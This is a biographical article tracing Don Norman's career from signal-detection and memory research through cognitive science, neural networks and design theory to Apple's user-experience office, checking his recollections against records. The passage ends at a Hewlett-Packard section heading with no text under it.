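# Don Norman's career: from psychology at Penn to cognitive science and design at UC San Diego

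## Engineering, mathematical psychology and memory research, 1957 to 1975

Donald A. Norman (born December 25, 1935) is an American cognitive scientist and writer on design. His best-known book, *The Design of Everyday Things*, first published in 1988 as *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, explains why people struggle with doors, stoves and telephones. Norman trained as an electrical engineer, took a doctorate in psychology and helped found cognitive science, the study of mind and intelligence across psychology, computer science, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. He then left academia for Apple and other companies, and later returned to teach design. His career is of interest because he applied ideas about perception, memory and error from the laboratory to machines and household objects. Most of the story comes from Norman himself, often decades after the events, but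 parts of it can be checked against his early papers and some university records.

Norman (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives these dates for the main posts:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1957–1959 | Assistant instructor, then instructor, Moore School of Electrical Engineering, University of Pennsylvania |
| 1962–1966 | Postdoctoral fellow, then lecturer and research fellow, Harvard University |
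| 1966–1993 | Associate professor, then professor of psychology, University of California, San Diego (department chair 1974–1978) |
| 1988–1993 | Founding chair, Department of Cognitive Science, UC San Diego |
| 1993–1997 | Apple Fellow; also a vice president from 1995 |
| 1997–1998 | Executive, Hewlett-Packard |
| 1998–present | Co-founder and principal, Nielsen Norman Group (emeritus since 2019) |
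| 1999–2001 | President, Cardean Learning Systems, UNext |
| 2001–2010 | Professor, Northwestern University |
| 2014–2020 | Founding director, Design Lab, UC San Diego |

### From computers to psychology

Norman was a radio amateur as a boy and studied electrical engineering at MIT. In *Professor Don Norman*, an autobiographical essay, he recalls that digital computers were so new that most undergraduates preferred analog ones. He used an analog machine for his undergraduate thesis. He spent one summer at Remington Rand in Minneapolis, on a team that devised reliability tests for circuits in an early transistorized computer. After graduating in 1957, he joined the Burroughs Corporation, a computer manufacturer in Pennsylvania. According to the San Diego Reader's *Don Norman and The Psychology of Everyday Things*, a profile from the mid-1990s, Burroughs offered to send him to graduate school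 at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). Penn then offered him its own stipend, and he resigned from the company.

Norman chose Penn for its computers, since engineers there had built ENIAC, one of the first electronic digital machines. But those engineers had left to start a company, and Penn did not teach computer science. The university was considering starting a department, but Norman would have had to wait four or five years to be its first student. He took a master's degree in electrical engineering in 1959 and looked elsewhere.

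When Norman retells this part of his career, he mentions a new psychology chair with a physics doctorate, usually without naming him. The University of Pennsylvania's *The new department under Bush* identifies him as Robert R. Bush, who had a first degree in electrical engineering and a Princeton doctorate in physics, and who had moved into the mathematical theory of learning. Bush became chair in July 1958 and rebuilt the department. By 1964, only six of its 22 full-time members dated from before his arrival. One of his first recruits was R. Duncan Luce, a former mathematician.

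Norman heard Bush speak at the engineering school. He recalled on the podcast Design Matters that he told Bush afterwards that if he could not build intelligent machines, he could at least study the human one. Bush replied, "You don't know anything about psychology – that's wonderful. We want you." Norman's memory is the only source for the exchange, but it fits a chair who had also come to psychology from outside. The Franklin Institute (2006) quotes Norman's reasoning that the brain was "the other computational device".

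The department first had Norman, its new engineer, install buzzers between the faculty offices and the secretary's. Then it asked him to write a program to test his advisor's theories. Penn's only computer, a Univac I, filled a room and contained about 5,000 vacuum tubes. Its memory held 1,000 words, stored as pulses traveling through a tube of mercury. Norman would sign out the whole machine for an hour and type in his instructions in machine language, the codes that the hardware executes directly. To run a psychological theory on the machine, he had to spell out every step of it.

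### Sensory thresholds and response bias

Luce supervised Norman's doctorate, and Norman was among the first graduates of Penn's mathematical psychology group, according to *Donald Norman, PhD*, a tribute from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. His 1962 thesis was about sensory thresholds and response biases in detection experiments. He later joked on the podcast *The Design Psychologist* that his doctorate in psychology made him an expert in how the ear works.

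In a typical detection experiment, a listener hears noise on every trial, and on some trials the experimenter adds a faint tone. The listener then says yes or no, depending on whether they think there was a tone. A yes when the tone was present is a hit, and a yes when there was only noise is a false alarm. The answer depends on the listener's willingness to say yes as well as on their hearing. A listener who hates to miss a tone will say yes on weak evidence, while a cautious one will need stronger evidence. Until the 1950s most researchers used a simple threshold model. Then, according to the National Academies, theorists began to split detection into a sensory process and a separate decision process, each with its own parameter.

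Luce's version kept the threshold but allowed for the decision. On each trial the listener is in one of two internal states, "detect" or "no detect". The tone produces the detect state with probability q(s). Noise alone sometimes produces it too, with probability q(n). In the detect state the listener says yes. In the other state the listener still says yes with probability t, which measures bias and has nothing to do with hearing. So:

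hit rate = q(s) + t(1 − q(s))

false-alarm rate = q(n) + t(1 − q(n))

If q(s) = 0.7, q(n) = 0.2 and t = 0.5, the hit rate is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, and the false-alarm rate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. Over 1,000 trials with a tone and 1,000 without, this listener says yes 1,450 times. A tone put the listener in the detect state in only 700 of those cases, fewer than half. The rest came from noise that passed for a tone or from willingness to say yes, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the answer alone. If the same listener becomes more cautious and t drops to 0.1, the rates fall to 0.73 and 0.28 with no change in hearing.

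The older model set q(n) at zero, on the assumption that noise alone never crosses the threshold. Every false alarm is then a guess, and an experimenter can correct for guessing with this formula: (hits − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms). For the listener above, this gives 0.25 / 0.40, or 0.625, when the true value of q(s) is 0.7. The result is too low because the correction treats some real, if mistaken, sensations as guesses. A better method is to change the listener's bias on purpose, with instructions or payments, and plot hits against false alarms. As t rises from 0 to 1, the points run along a straight line from (0.2, 0.7) to (1, 1), whereas a change in hearing would move the line.

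Norman published this work in several papers in 1963 and 1964. He tied it to the "neural quantum" theory that sensation grows in small steps rather than smoothly. In 1973, after his interest in the ear had ended, he was still answering a critic on this question in *Science*, under the title "Is sensation continuous or quantal?"

A related measure gave Norman the name of his website, jnd.org. The just noticeable difference, or jnd, is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can reliably notice. Measuring it by asking people whether they noticed a change has the same weakness as the detection task, because people who say yes freely will seem to have sharper senses. Norman also meant the name as a joke about wanting to make a difference that people would notice.

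### "Primary memory" at Harvard

Norman moved to Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in 1962 on a National Science Foundation fellowship. He had found most of Penn's psychology program dull, and he told the San Diego Reader that he really learned psychology at Harvard. There he discovered William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist who had separated "primary" memory, for what has not yet left consciousness, from "secondary" memory, for what a person has to bring back to mind. Norman used both terms in his work with Nancy Waugh of Harvard Medical School.

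Waugh and Norman asked why people forget a new item so quickly when they do not repeat it to themselves. Its trace might fade within seconds, or later items might interfere with it. These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary life because more things happen as more time passes. In *Primary Memory* (1965), Waugh and Norman separated them by varying how fast they presented a list.

Each list had 16 digits. The last one, which came with a high-pitched tone, had occurred exactly once before, and the participant had to write down the digit that had followed it the first time. In the list 3 8 1 6 4 2 7 0 5 9 8 3 1 6 2 5, the final 5 is the probe and the right answer is 9. Six digits come after that 9, counting the probe. Waugh and Norman played their lists at either one digit a second or four, so those six digits would take six seconds in a slow list and one and a half in a fast one. If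 time alone caused forgetting, a digit with three others after it in a slow list should be recalled as well as a digit with twelve after it in a fast list, since three seconds pass in both cases. If later digits caused it, recall should depend on how many there were, and the speed should not matter.

Four Harvard undergraduates each took part in 12 sessions. Waugh and Norman told them to avoid rehearsal by "thinking only of the last digit you have heard". Recall dropped steeply as the number of later digits grew, to about 7 percent with twelve. The difference between the two speeds was small and not statistically reliable. Waugh and Norman concluded that newer items displace older ones, and that interference causes far more of this kind of forgetting than the passage of time does.

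This left them with a puzzle, because people in ordinary memory experiments often recall a word after 20 others have followed it. Their solution was a model with two stores. Everything a person attends to enters primary memory, which holds only a few items and loses old ones as new ones arrive. Rehearsal keeps an item there and may also copy it into secondary memory, which is larger and more stable. An item can be in both at once. If P is the chance that it is in primary memory and S the chance that it is in secondary memory, the chance of recall is

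R = P + S − PS

and therefore P = (R − S) / (1 − S). This has the same form as the old correction for guessing, with secondary memory in the place of the guess. Suppose people recall 20 percent of the words from the middle of a long list, which must come from secondary memory, and 60 percent of the words at some position near the end. Then P for that position is 0.40 / 0.80, or one half. Waugh and Norman applied the formula to word-list experiments by several researchers, in which S ranged from .08 to .45, and recovered roughly the same curve for P that the digits had given.

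An appreciable number of points fell outside the confidence limits, and the model did not fit the results of a well-known 1959 experiment by Peterson and Peterson, perhaps because the participants had not counted at a steady rate. Waugh and Norman also admitted that they could not define an "item". Single digits, nonsense syllables and whole words all seemed to count as one.

Four participants are also very few to support a claim that speed makes no difference. Poitras, Péléja and colleagues repeated the test in two studies in 2020, reported in *A Replication of Waugh and Norman (1965) Primary Memory study*. FORRT's *Primary memory*, an entry in a catalog of replications, classes both outcomes as mixed. People again recalled a digit better when fewer others followed it, but speed also mattered. Recall was best when few digits followed and the rate was slow, while the rate made little difference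 when seven or more followed. This counts against the 1965 claim about speed, but it hardly supports the theory of decay, which predicts worse recall from slow lists.

### Human information processing at San Diego

Norman left Harvard in 1966 after someone at a cocktail party mentioned two new psychology departments in Southern California. He chose UC San Diego after one visit. The department had three members, and its founder, George Mandler, was setting up a Center for Human Information Processing. The San Diego Reader reports that Norman arrived as a tenured full professor, but Norman lists associate professor as his first post there, which is more likely.

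Norman had been practicing human information processing since Penn. This approach explains perception, memory and action as stages that take in, store and transform information, as a machine might. His undergraduate course on it grew into *Human Information Processing* (1972), an introductory textbook he wrote with his colleague Peter Lindsay. The book was popular, and translations of its second edition appeared in seven languages. FABBS credits it with helping to bring the approach into psychology. Norman says it "ruined" him, because an introductory text has to cover everything, and after writing one he could not go back to narrow experiments.

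Some of the wider questions came from Mandler. One was "What is Luria's telephone number?", referring to the Russian psychologist. People immediately say they don't know, but when asked for their own number from three houses ago, which they may well know, they think for a long time. The quick "I don't know" suggests that people can judge what their memory contains without searching all of it. If they searched memory like a list, from end to end, the unknown number should take longest, because the search would fail only after reaching the end. Explaining this requires a theory of how memory organizes knowledge, which the 1965 model of two stores did not include.

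Norman worked on that problem with Lindsay and David Rumelhart, another San Diego psychologist, and the group took its name, LNR, from their initials. Their models were semantic networks, in which points stand for concepts or events and labeled links stand for the relations between them. The sentence "Mary gave John a book" becomes a point for the act of giving, with links to Mary as giver, John as receiver and the book as the thing given. To answer a question about John, a program can start at the point for John and follow the links instead of searching everything in memory. The San Diego networks were "active" because they held procedures as well as facts, so a program could run part of its stored knowledge. *Explorations in Cognition* (1975), by Norman, Rumelhart and the LNR Research Group, collected the laboratory's papers, including one chapter on the network and another on its computer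 implementation.

Norman said that psychologists found this way of thinking "scandalous" and shunned him, while researchers in artificial intelligence invited him to join them. He attributed this to the continuing influence on American psychology of behaviorism, the school of B. F. Skinner, which studied only responses that an observer could measure. "Psychologists didn't go inside the head," he told the San Diego Reader. People who wrote programs to store facts and answer questions did not limit themselves this way, and they could build a theory of memory that took the form of a network. Norman gave talks at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, presented the networks at an artificial intelligence conference in 1973, and became a consultant to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center the same year.

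Norman's welcome is well documented, but there is less evidence that he was shunned. *Psychological Review*, a leading psychology journal, published his papers in 1964, 1965 and 1968, and his department made him its chair in 1974. He was also less alone than he remembers. He has said that hardly anyone had studied human memory before, yet Waugh and Norman cite research on forgetting from 1932 onward and note that the British psychologist Donald Broadbent had described a store much like their primary memory in 1958. Norman may well have met hostility from behaviorists, but by 1975 his approach had a textbook, a research center and journals of its own. He still found psychology too confined, which later led him to start a separate department of cognitive science. Rumelhart went on to work on neural networks, which learn by changing the strengths of connections between simple units.

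## Building cognitive science and turning to design at UC San Diego, 1974 to 1993

As chair of psychology from 1974, Norman "felt stifled by the limited approaches", but it took him more than a decade to get a separate department for cognitive science. He became director of a cognitive science program in 1977 and of an Institute for Cognitive Science in 1981. The Cognitive Science Society held its founding meeting on the campus in 1979. Norman was the society's secretary-treasurer for the first three years and then its chair, and he edited the journal *Cognitive Science* from 1981 to 1984.

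According to UC San Diego's *Department History*, the 1979 meeting gave the field international visibility. The university decided in 1986 to set up a department of cognitive science, the first in the world, and Norman became its founding chair in 1988.

Norman says he started the department. In *A key chapter in AI began here*, published in June 2026, Carol Padden, the university's dean of social sciences, gave much of the credit to Jeff Elman, a founding member who studied language and later became dean. Padden did not mention Norman, but her article was a tribute to Elman on the anniversary of his death, so the omission means little. Norman was away for much of 1986, on sabbatical in England and then at a computer research company. Colleagues probably did a good deal of the work that year, but he had already been running the program for nine years.

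### Neural networks

Norman's program also brought Geoffrey Hinton to San Diego. The Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research with unexpected benefits, honored Hinton, Rumelhart and James McClelland for their work there. According to the award's history of the project, Norman won money from the Sloan Foundation to bring together young scientists from several fields. In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) thanked the foundation for a grant to the program.

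Hinton had finished a doctorate in artificial intelligence and left academia before he saw San Diego's advertisement. The program rejected him. He later accepted a postdoctoral job elsewhere, and within two hours San Diego called to offer him a place. He was a visiting scholar from 1978 to 1980 and returned in the spring of 1982, according to UC San Diego's *Nobel Prize Winner, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton*.

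By then Rumelhart was losing faith in models that worked like computer programs, applying explicit rules to symbols. A rule for the English past tense might be "add d if the verb ends in e, otherwise add ed". Such models had trouble with context. People may read the same ambiguous shape as an H in one word and an A in another, so they cannot be identifying every letter before they start on the word. Rumelhart and McClelland, who had joined the department in 1974, built a network of simple units in which letters and possible words influence each other while both are still being identified. Norman, the senior scientist in the laboratory, supported Rumelhart's change of direction.

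In a later essay, Norman wrote that part of his research group "ended up inventing Neural Networks". The Golden Goose Award's history of neural networks starts much earlier, with Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958, a learning procedure that he ran on a five-ton computer. After 50 trials, the computer could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The Perceptron had only one layer of connections that could learn, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of such networks.

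Suppose, for example, that a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies the inputs by the connection strengths w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and switches on if the sum is above a threshold θ. When both inputs are 0 the sum is 0, so θ must be at least 0. Each input alone has to be enough, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. No choice of strengths avoids this. Adding a second unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem if the added unit switches on only when both inputs are 1 and then keeps the output unit off.

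Learning the strengths of connections to units in the middle is hard because the correct answer is known only for the output. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output, calculates backward how much each connection contributed to it, and then changes each strength slightly to reduce the error. Several researchers had explored related ideas, but Rumelhart, with Hinton and the mathematician Ronald Williams, developed the method systematically and published it in *Nature* in 1986. Rumelhart and McClelland's two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* came out the same year and revived interest in neural networks.

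The San Diego group did not invent neural networks, and Norman's chronology is wrong too. He places the work after the department was founded, but the main publications appeared in 1986 and Rumelhart left for Stanford in 1987. Norman was more careful in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering David E. Rumelhart (1942-2011)*, where he wrote that Rumelhart "helped bring about modern connectionism", another name for the neural network approach. Norman mainly found money and people and supported Rumelhart, though the two also wrote a simulation of typing in which some fingers moved toward their keys before their turn. One of Norman's doctoral students, Michael Jordan, became a leading researcher in machine learning at Berkeley.

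### Three Mile Island

Norman's interests were moving toward machines and the people who operate them. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours before the operators realized it. The accident destroyed the reactor and was first blamed on human error. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) recalls serving on a committee that looked into why the operators had made so many mistakes. The committee concluded that the control rooms were so badly designed that error was inevitable.

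The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored a separate study of how control-room design, training and emergency procedures had affected the operators, and its analysts reached similar conclusions. *Case study Three Mile Island* quotes their finding that the information operators needed was "too often non-existent, poorly located".

Norman calls the accident life-changing because it persuaded him to work on "the interface between people and technology". It probably redirected an interest he already had. He submitted his main paper on human error in May 1980, before the nuclear safety consulting that his curriculum vitae dates to 1981–1984. He later studied aviation safety with support from the Navy and NASA, and started a course called "Cognitive Engineering". According to Google Design, he also advised on refitting the plant's other reactor, which ran until 2019.

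### Action slips

A slip is an error in which a person intends the right action but does something else. For *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Norman examined about 1,000 incidents. Some 200 came from his own collection, which his laboratory helped build. The others included pilot errors, official accident reports and everyday errors collected by the British psychologist James Reason. Norman limited his own collection to slips that the person who made them or an observer had recorded immediately, and he tried to find out what the person had been thinking and how they had discovered the error.

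Norman explained slips with a theory of how people carry out familiar actions. Each action has a schema, an organized unit of memory that can guide movement. The intention to drive home activates a high-level schema, which activates others for steering, braking and following the route. Each of these takes effect when the right conditions trigger it, so the driver can talk to a passenger on the way. If Norman wants to stop at the fish store, an extra schema must trigger at the turnoff. If it is not active enough at that moment, he follows his usual route and arrives home "fishless".

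The theory gives three main classes of slip:

- **Forming the intention.** The person misreads the situation or specifies the action too loosely. Someone meant to throw a dirty T-shirt into the laundry basket and threw it into the toilet, a container of similar shape in a different room.
- **Activating schemas.** The wrong schema becomes active, or the right one fades too early. A person counting pages at a copying machine went on from 10 to "Jack, Queen, King" after recently playing cards.
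- **Triggering schemas.** An active schema starts at the wrong time or never starts. A runner who was counting steps planned to greet a woman on the path. She said "Good morning", and the runner answered "Thirty-three".

Some slips were obviously connected to design. One experimental text editor had a mode for entering text and another for giving commands. A user who typed the word "edit" into a manuscript while the editor was in command mode destroyed the manuscript and lost the ability to undo this. The user had typed correctly for the mode they thought the editor was in. A designer could prevent this error by making the mode obvious, or at least limit the damage by keeping the undo command available.

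Norman gave no percentages for the different kinds of slip in his collection, because people choose which errors to record and miss many others. The classes also overlap. For example, a man who picked up his office phone and shouted "Come in" may have misread the situation or followed a strong habit. The collection was good evidence that certain kinds of error occur, but weaker evidence for the mechanism behind them. Norman suggested testing the mechanism by provoking slips in the laboratory.

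Norman was also interested in why people fail to notice their slips. One driver kept asking a passenger to adjust the window when he meant the mirror, despite the confusion this caused. Norman thought the driver was checking whether he had pronounced the word properly, which he had, and not whether it was the right word. Abigail Sellen, one of Norman's doctoral students, extended this work with a diary study of nearly 600 everyday errors, which she reported in *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994).

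### User Centered System Design

Norman and Stephen Draper, a visitor to his group, edited *User Centered System Design* (1986), whose initials are also those of the university. In his own chapter, Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, started from the fact that people think about a task in different terms from the ones a machine works in. Someone filling a bath cares about the temperature and the total flow. Traditional faucets control the flow of hot water, h, and of cold water, c. If the hot water is at 60°C and the cold at 10°C, then:

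total flow = h + c

temperature = (60h + 10c) / (h + c)

With 4 liters a minute from each faucet, the bath gets 8 liters a minute at 35°C. Opening the hot faucet to 5 liters raises the temperature to about 38°C and the flow to 9 liters. To change only the temperature, the bather has to turn both faucets, for example to 5 liters of hot and 3 of cold, which gives 8 liters at about 41°C. A single lever that moves one way for flow and another for temperature lets the bather control each directly.

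Norman described two gaps between people and machines. The *gulf of execution* lies between what a person intends and the actions the machine makes available. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between the state of the machine and the person's understanding of it. He credited his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins with the idea of a gulf that the user and designer must bridge.

His refrigerator had both problems. Its two controls were marked "freezer" and "fresh food", which suggested that each set the temperature of its own compartment, but they affected each other. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat, and that the second control divided the cold air between the compartments. The instructions did not explain this, and they told the owner to wait 24 hours after each adjustment, by which time it was easy to forget what the adjustment had been.

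To show where such problems arise, Norman divided an action into seven stages. His example, slightly simplified here, was a person using a word processor of the time, which required formatting codes in the text:

1. Establish the goal: a letter that looks right.
2. Form an intention: change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs.
3. Specify the actions: replace one formatting code with another throughout the file.
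4. Execute them: type the commands.
5. Perceive the result: look at a new printout.
6. Interpret it: recognize that the paragraphs are now blocks.
7. Evaluate it: decide whether the letter looks better.

Stages 2 to 4 cross the gulf of execution, and stages 5 to 7 cross the gulf of evaluation. A design that helps at one stage can hinder another. A menu reminds people what they can do, which helps them form an intention, but it often makes the action itself slower than typing a command.

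Norman called this an "approximate theory" and did not believe the mind has seven separate stages. In talks over the previous two years he had counted four. People also skip stages, repeat them or start in the middle, as a plant operator does when an alarm sounds before they have a goal. The list is most useful as a set of questions for a designer, such as whether people can tell what actions are possible and whether they can see what has happened.

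The refrigerator's owner also lacked a good conceptual model, a working idea of how the device operates. Norman pointed out that designers have their own model but cannot pass it directly to users. Users form theirs from what he called the system image, which includes the controls, displays, labels, manuals and error messages. If the refrigerator's labels had shown that one knob set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air, its owner could have worked out how to use it. Norman cited the spreadsheet as a success because it matched how accountants and budget planners already thought about their work.

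### The Psychology of Everyday Things

Norman spent October 1985 to April 1986 at a psychology research unit in Cambridge, England, where he had trouble with the doors, light switches and water taps. He realized that the principles he had been applying to cockpits, power plants and computers also applied to household objects. This led him to write *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988). The 1990 paperback changed the title to *The Design of Everyday Things* but kept the text the same. An edition with a new preface followed in 2002, and in 2013 Norman published a full revision that added material on emotion and two chapters on how companies design products.

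The stove is one of the book's best-known examples. Most stoves have four burners in a rectangle and four knobs in a row. The first knob could control any of the four burners, the second any of the remaining three, and so on, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible pairings. The cook cannot tell from the arrangement which is correct. If the two knobs on the left clearly control the two burners on the left, only four pairings remain, because the knobs on each side can still be matched to their burners in two ways. If the knobs form a rectangle like the burners, each knob's position shows which burner it controls, so the cook does not have to remember the pairings or read labels.

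Norman calls this a natural mapping, a match between the layout of controls and the layout of the things they control. It moves knowledge from the cook's head into the world, where anyone can see it. It also helps people who know their stove, who may still turn on the wrong burner when distracted. When engineers objected to Norman's criticisms, he would ask whether they had ever done this. They said yes, but that those were errors. He answered that people will always make errors, so designers have to plan for them.

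Norman often supports such claims with stories. A friend of his once got trapped between two rows of glass doors at a European post office. The doors had no visible hinges or pillars, so after moving slightly to one side he pushed on the hinged edges, which did not move. He escaped by following other people out. The story is not evidence of how often people have trouble with glass doors, but it makes the cause clear and suggests a remedy, such as a plate on the side to push.

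### Affordances and signifiers

The book also introduced designers to the term "affordance", which the psychologist James J. Gibson had coined for an action that an object makes possible for a particular person or animal. A chair, for example, affords lifting to a strong adult but not to a small child. Norman had argued with Gibson for years, often over beer, and Gibson would end their discussions by turning off his hearing aids. Gibson believed that people perceive affordances directly, while Norman insisted that the brain must first interpret information from the senses.

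For Gibson, an affordance existed whether or not anyone could perceive it, so the glass doors afforded opening even while Norman's friend was stuck. In the 1988 book, Norman used the term to mean affordances that people can perceive, as he acknowledged in *Signifiers, Not Affordances* (2008).

 McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, found that he had changed Gibson's meaning and that his original definition was ambiguous. 

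Designers then broadened the word's meaning further. When they drew a circle on a screen to show where to click, they would say that they had "put an affordance there". Norman objected to this usage in *Affordance, Conventions, and Design* (1999). A person can touch any point on a touch screen whether or not there is a circle, so the circle adds no new possible action and only shows where touching will be useful.

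Designers did need a word for the circle, and Norman eventually offered them "signifier", a perceivable sign of what action is possible and where. The term became central to the 2013 edition. In its preface, Norman traces it to his book *Living with Complexity*, though he had already used it in the 2008 column. A signifier may be deliberate, like a plate on a door, or accidental, like a trail that walkers have left across a field. It can also mislead. Norman once saw a row of upright pipes that seemed to block a service road in a park, but they were made of rubber, and a park vehicle drove straight through them.

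The new term let Norman return "affordance" to something close to Gibson's meaning, a relationship that exists even when nobody notices it. He now told designers that signifiers mattered more to their work. This cleared up much of the confusion over vocabulary, but it did not settle his disagreement with Gibson about how perception works. Critics, including the internet artist Olia Lialina in *Once Again, The Doorknob* (2019), continued to object to how he had used Gibson's theory.

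## Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Nielsen Norman Group and UNext, 1993 to 2001

Norman told the San Diego Reader that he could have stayed happily at UC San Diego until he "retired or died", and that this worried him. He had also come to think that academics mostly answered questions from earlier academic research. Two offers led him to leave. The university was short of money and offered its most senior professors early retirement. Then a friend with $100 million in start-up capital asked him to join Interval Research, a new technology laboratory in Silicon Valley. When Norman looked for a competing offer, an acquaintance at Apple suggested that he become an Apple Fellow, a senior researcher who could choose his own projects.

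Norman spent a full day at each company, pretending he already worked there. The meetings at Interval sounded like the ones he had with his graduate students, while people at Apple were already building products from ideas he had only been thinking about. He thought he had 10 or 15 working years left, so he chose Apple and asked to work on products instead of research. He already knew Apple, which he lists among his consulting clients from 1988. The Reader dates his resignation to the fall of 1992 and his curriculum vitae has him at Apple from 1993, which may both be right. He says he was 56 when he compared the two companies, which would place the comparison before his 57th birthday on December 25, 1992.

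### The User Experience Architect's Office

Norman's title at Apple was User Experience Architect, and he set up a small office under that name. Its members included Austin Henderson, Harry Saddler and Tom Erickson, all specialists in how people interact with computers. In a preface to Norman's *Design as Practiced* (1996), the computer scientist Terry Winograd explains that the office wanted such specialists on a product team from the first idea onward. At the time, Apple's specialists worked in separate groups across its divisions, and the industrial designers were in the hardware division.

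Norman, Miller and Henderson (1995), in *What You See, Some of What's in the Future*, described the office's main innovation, a "User Experience Requirements Document" that a team would write at the start of a project. They reported that it had improved engineers' and marketing staff's attitudes to interface work, but they gave no figures and were judging their own program. They also named OpenDoc, a system for assembling documents from interchangeable software parts, as a product that had emphasized user experience from the beginning, but Apple dropped it in 1997.

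Norman had to change his own behavior too. At the university he would attack a colleague's ideas without meaning to attack the colleague. When he did the same at Apple, people went home hurt and stayed angry with him.

### The Macintosh power switch

The Macintosh power switch is the best-documented case of what Norman could and could not change at Apple. Some models had the switch on the front, others had it on the back, and some seemed to have none. On one design it was a button just under the floppy disk slot, where other brands put the eject button. Macintoshes ejected disks by software, so customers who pressed the button to eject a disk turned off the machine instead and could lose their work.

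After a customer's complaint on an internet newsgroup reached Apple, Norman and the director of industrial design went to the vice president who supervised three of the Macintosh divisions. The vice president asked them for a solution and assured them that Apple would follow it. Norman saw a chance for a small test of his plans to restructure the design process.

He found that nobody was in charge of the switch. Four divisions made Macintoshes, each with good reasons for its own choices. For the cheapest models, even an extra 50 cents could be too much. Portables had no room for some of the proposed switches, and servers needed one that nobody could press by accident. A team of three consulted about 30 people from across the company. After three months and roughly ten drafts, they still had no agreement.

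The hardest question was whether customers should see the power switch at all. A sudden loss of power could damage open files, so Apple wanted people to choose Shut Down from a menu and let the software close everything first. One reason to hide the switch was that Apple's service centers had found that nontechnical customers would use it if they saw it. But the menu did not work after a crash, so people then needed a switch they could find. Labeling the switch was also difficult because European standards authorities reserved Apple's earlier symbol, a vertical line inside a circle, for switches that cut all power. Apple put a triangle on its keyboard power key instead, because a triangle had no official meaning.

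The committee's final proposal had a key labeled "on/off" on the keyboard and a real power switch on the back. To force a crashed machine to turn off, the user would hold down the key for more than five seconds. Norman admitted that people had no obvious way to discover this, which violated his own principles, but he could think of nothing better within the constraints. Just before the final meeting, Apple and IBM agreed on a common hardware design that lacked the power circuit the proposal relied on. Norman later realized that the committee had never discussed removing the keyboard key or the Shut Down menu, because both were familiar at Apple. In a 2001 footnote, he wrote that most computers let users force them off by holding down a button, as many phones and laptops still do.

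Norman could get a vice president's attention and bring 30 people together, but he did not control any division's budget. The experience made him more sympathetic to designers. In the first draft of *The Design of Everyday Things* he had called them stupid. By 1995 he was telling Rheinfrank, in *A Conversation with Don Norman*, that there were no "dumb decisions", and that bad design came from people solving their own part of a problem in isolation. He also no longer thought that one person could design a product.

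### Who coined "user experience"?

Norman has given different accounts of the origin of the term "user experience". He told the San Diego Reader in the mid-1990s that he had invented it, and that it had largely replaced "human interface" at Apple. He later told the designer Peter Merholz by email, "I invented the term because I thought Human Interface and usability were too narrow". He wanted a phrase that also covered industrial design, graphics and a person's physical interaction with the machine. In a more recent essay, Norman shares the credit with "several hand-picked colleagues".

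Norman was not the first to use the phrase, which is older than his time at Apple. He says that he once asked Bing's chatbot where it came from, and the chatbot cited a 1986 chapter by Brenda Laurel, a researcher on computers and theater. The chapter appeared in *User Centered System Design*, which Norman had edited. He may have read the phrase there and forgotten it, or he may have combined the two ordinary words independently.

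Norman has a much better claim to the job title. Erickson took rough notes at a 1993 "user experience meeting" where Norman described his planned office. Erickson wrote its name as "User Interface Architect's office" but abbreviated it to "UEA", so he probably wrote "Interface" out of habit. Two years later, Norman and his colleagues presented "User Experience" at a conference as Apple's preferred name for all its interface work.

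The name also spread when staff left Apple. By 1997 Apple's research arm had a User Experience Research group. Russell (1998) mentions in *The ATG Knowledge Management Technologies Laboratory* that he had left Apple to manage a group with the same name at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. A whole profession now uses the term "user experience". Norman's office did a lot to start that, though many other people built the field. Norman does not know who shortened the phrase to "UX", and does not remember anyone at Apple doing so.

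### The end of Apple's research group

In 1995 Norman became vice president of the Advanced Technology Group, Apple's research arm, a post to which all Apple Fellows, including him, reported. Larry Tesler had started the group in October 1986, according to *The Apple Advanced Technology Group* (Miller, 1998). In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Larry Tesler, part 3* (2017), Tesler recalled that Apple was worried about running out of ideas to take from places like Xerox. Steve Jobs had left in 1985 and was no longer there to supply ideas. The group studied questions too long-term or too broad for any one product team. The Loop's *The legendary Apple research group that shaped our world* (2018) quotes an article that credits the group with QuickTime, Apple's video software, and HyperCard, which let people without programming training build linked screens of text and pictures.

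Norman took over as Apple was running out of money. In March 1997 the company announced 4,100 job cuts, about 30 percent of its work force (CNNfn, *Apple to cut 4,100 jobs*, 1997). In July the board forced out the chief executive, Gil Amelio, and gave Jobs, who had returned as an adviser, a larger role. The research group closed in September. At the time, three of the five teams in the laboratory that Russell described were passing research to Apple's product groups.

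In the podcast interview *Don Norman*, Norman told Kawasaki, a former Apple Fellow, that Jobs had fired him after asking what the group had ever done for Apple. Norman heard this from others, because Jobs never spoke to him. He agreed that a company close to bankruptcy could not afford a research group, but he thought Jobs should have acknowledged how much of the group's work Apple was using.

Some details in the interview are wrong. Norman said he arrived just as Jobs left and stayed about six years, but he arrived eight years after Jobs left and stayed four. He also said that after he called friends at Microsoft and IBM, all his people had new jobs within days. Many may have, but Russell went to Xerox, and a few teams stayed at Apple and moved into product groups. Three months later, members of those teams told Russell they had better access to the people making products but could do less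 long-term research.

### Hewlett-Packard and *The Invisible Computer*

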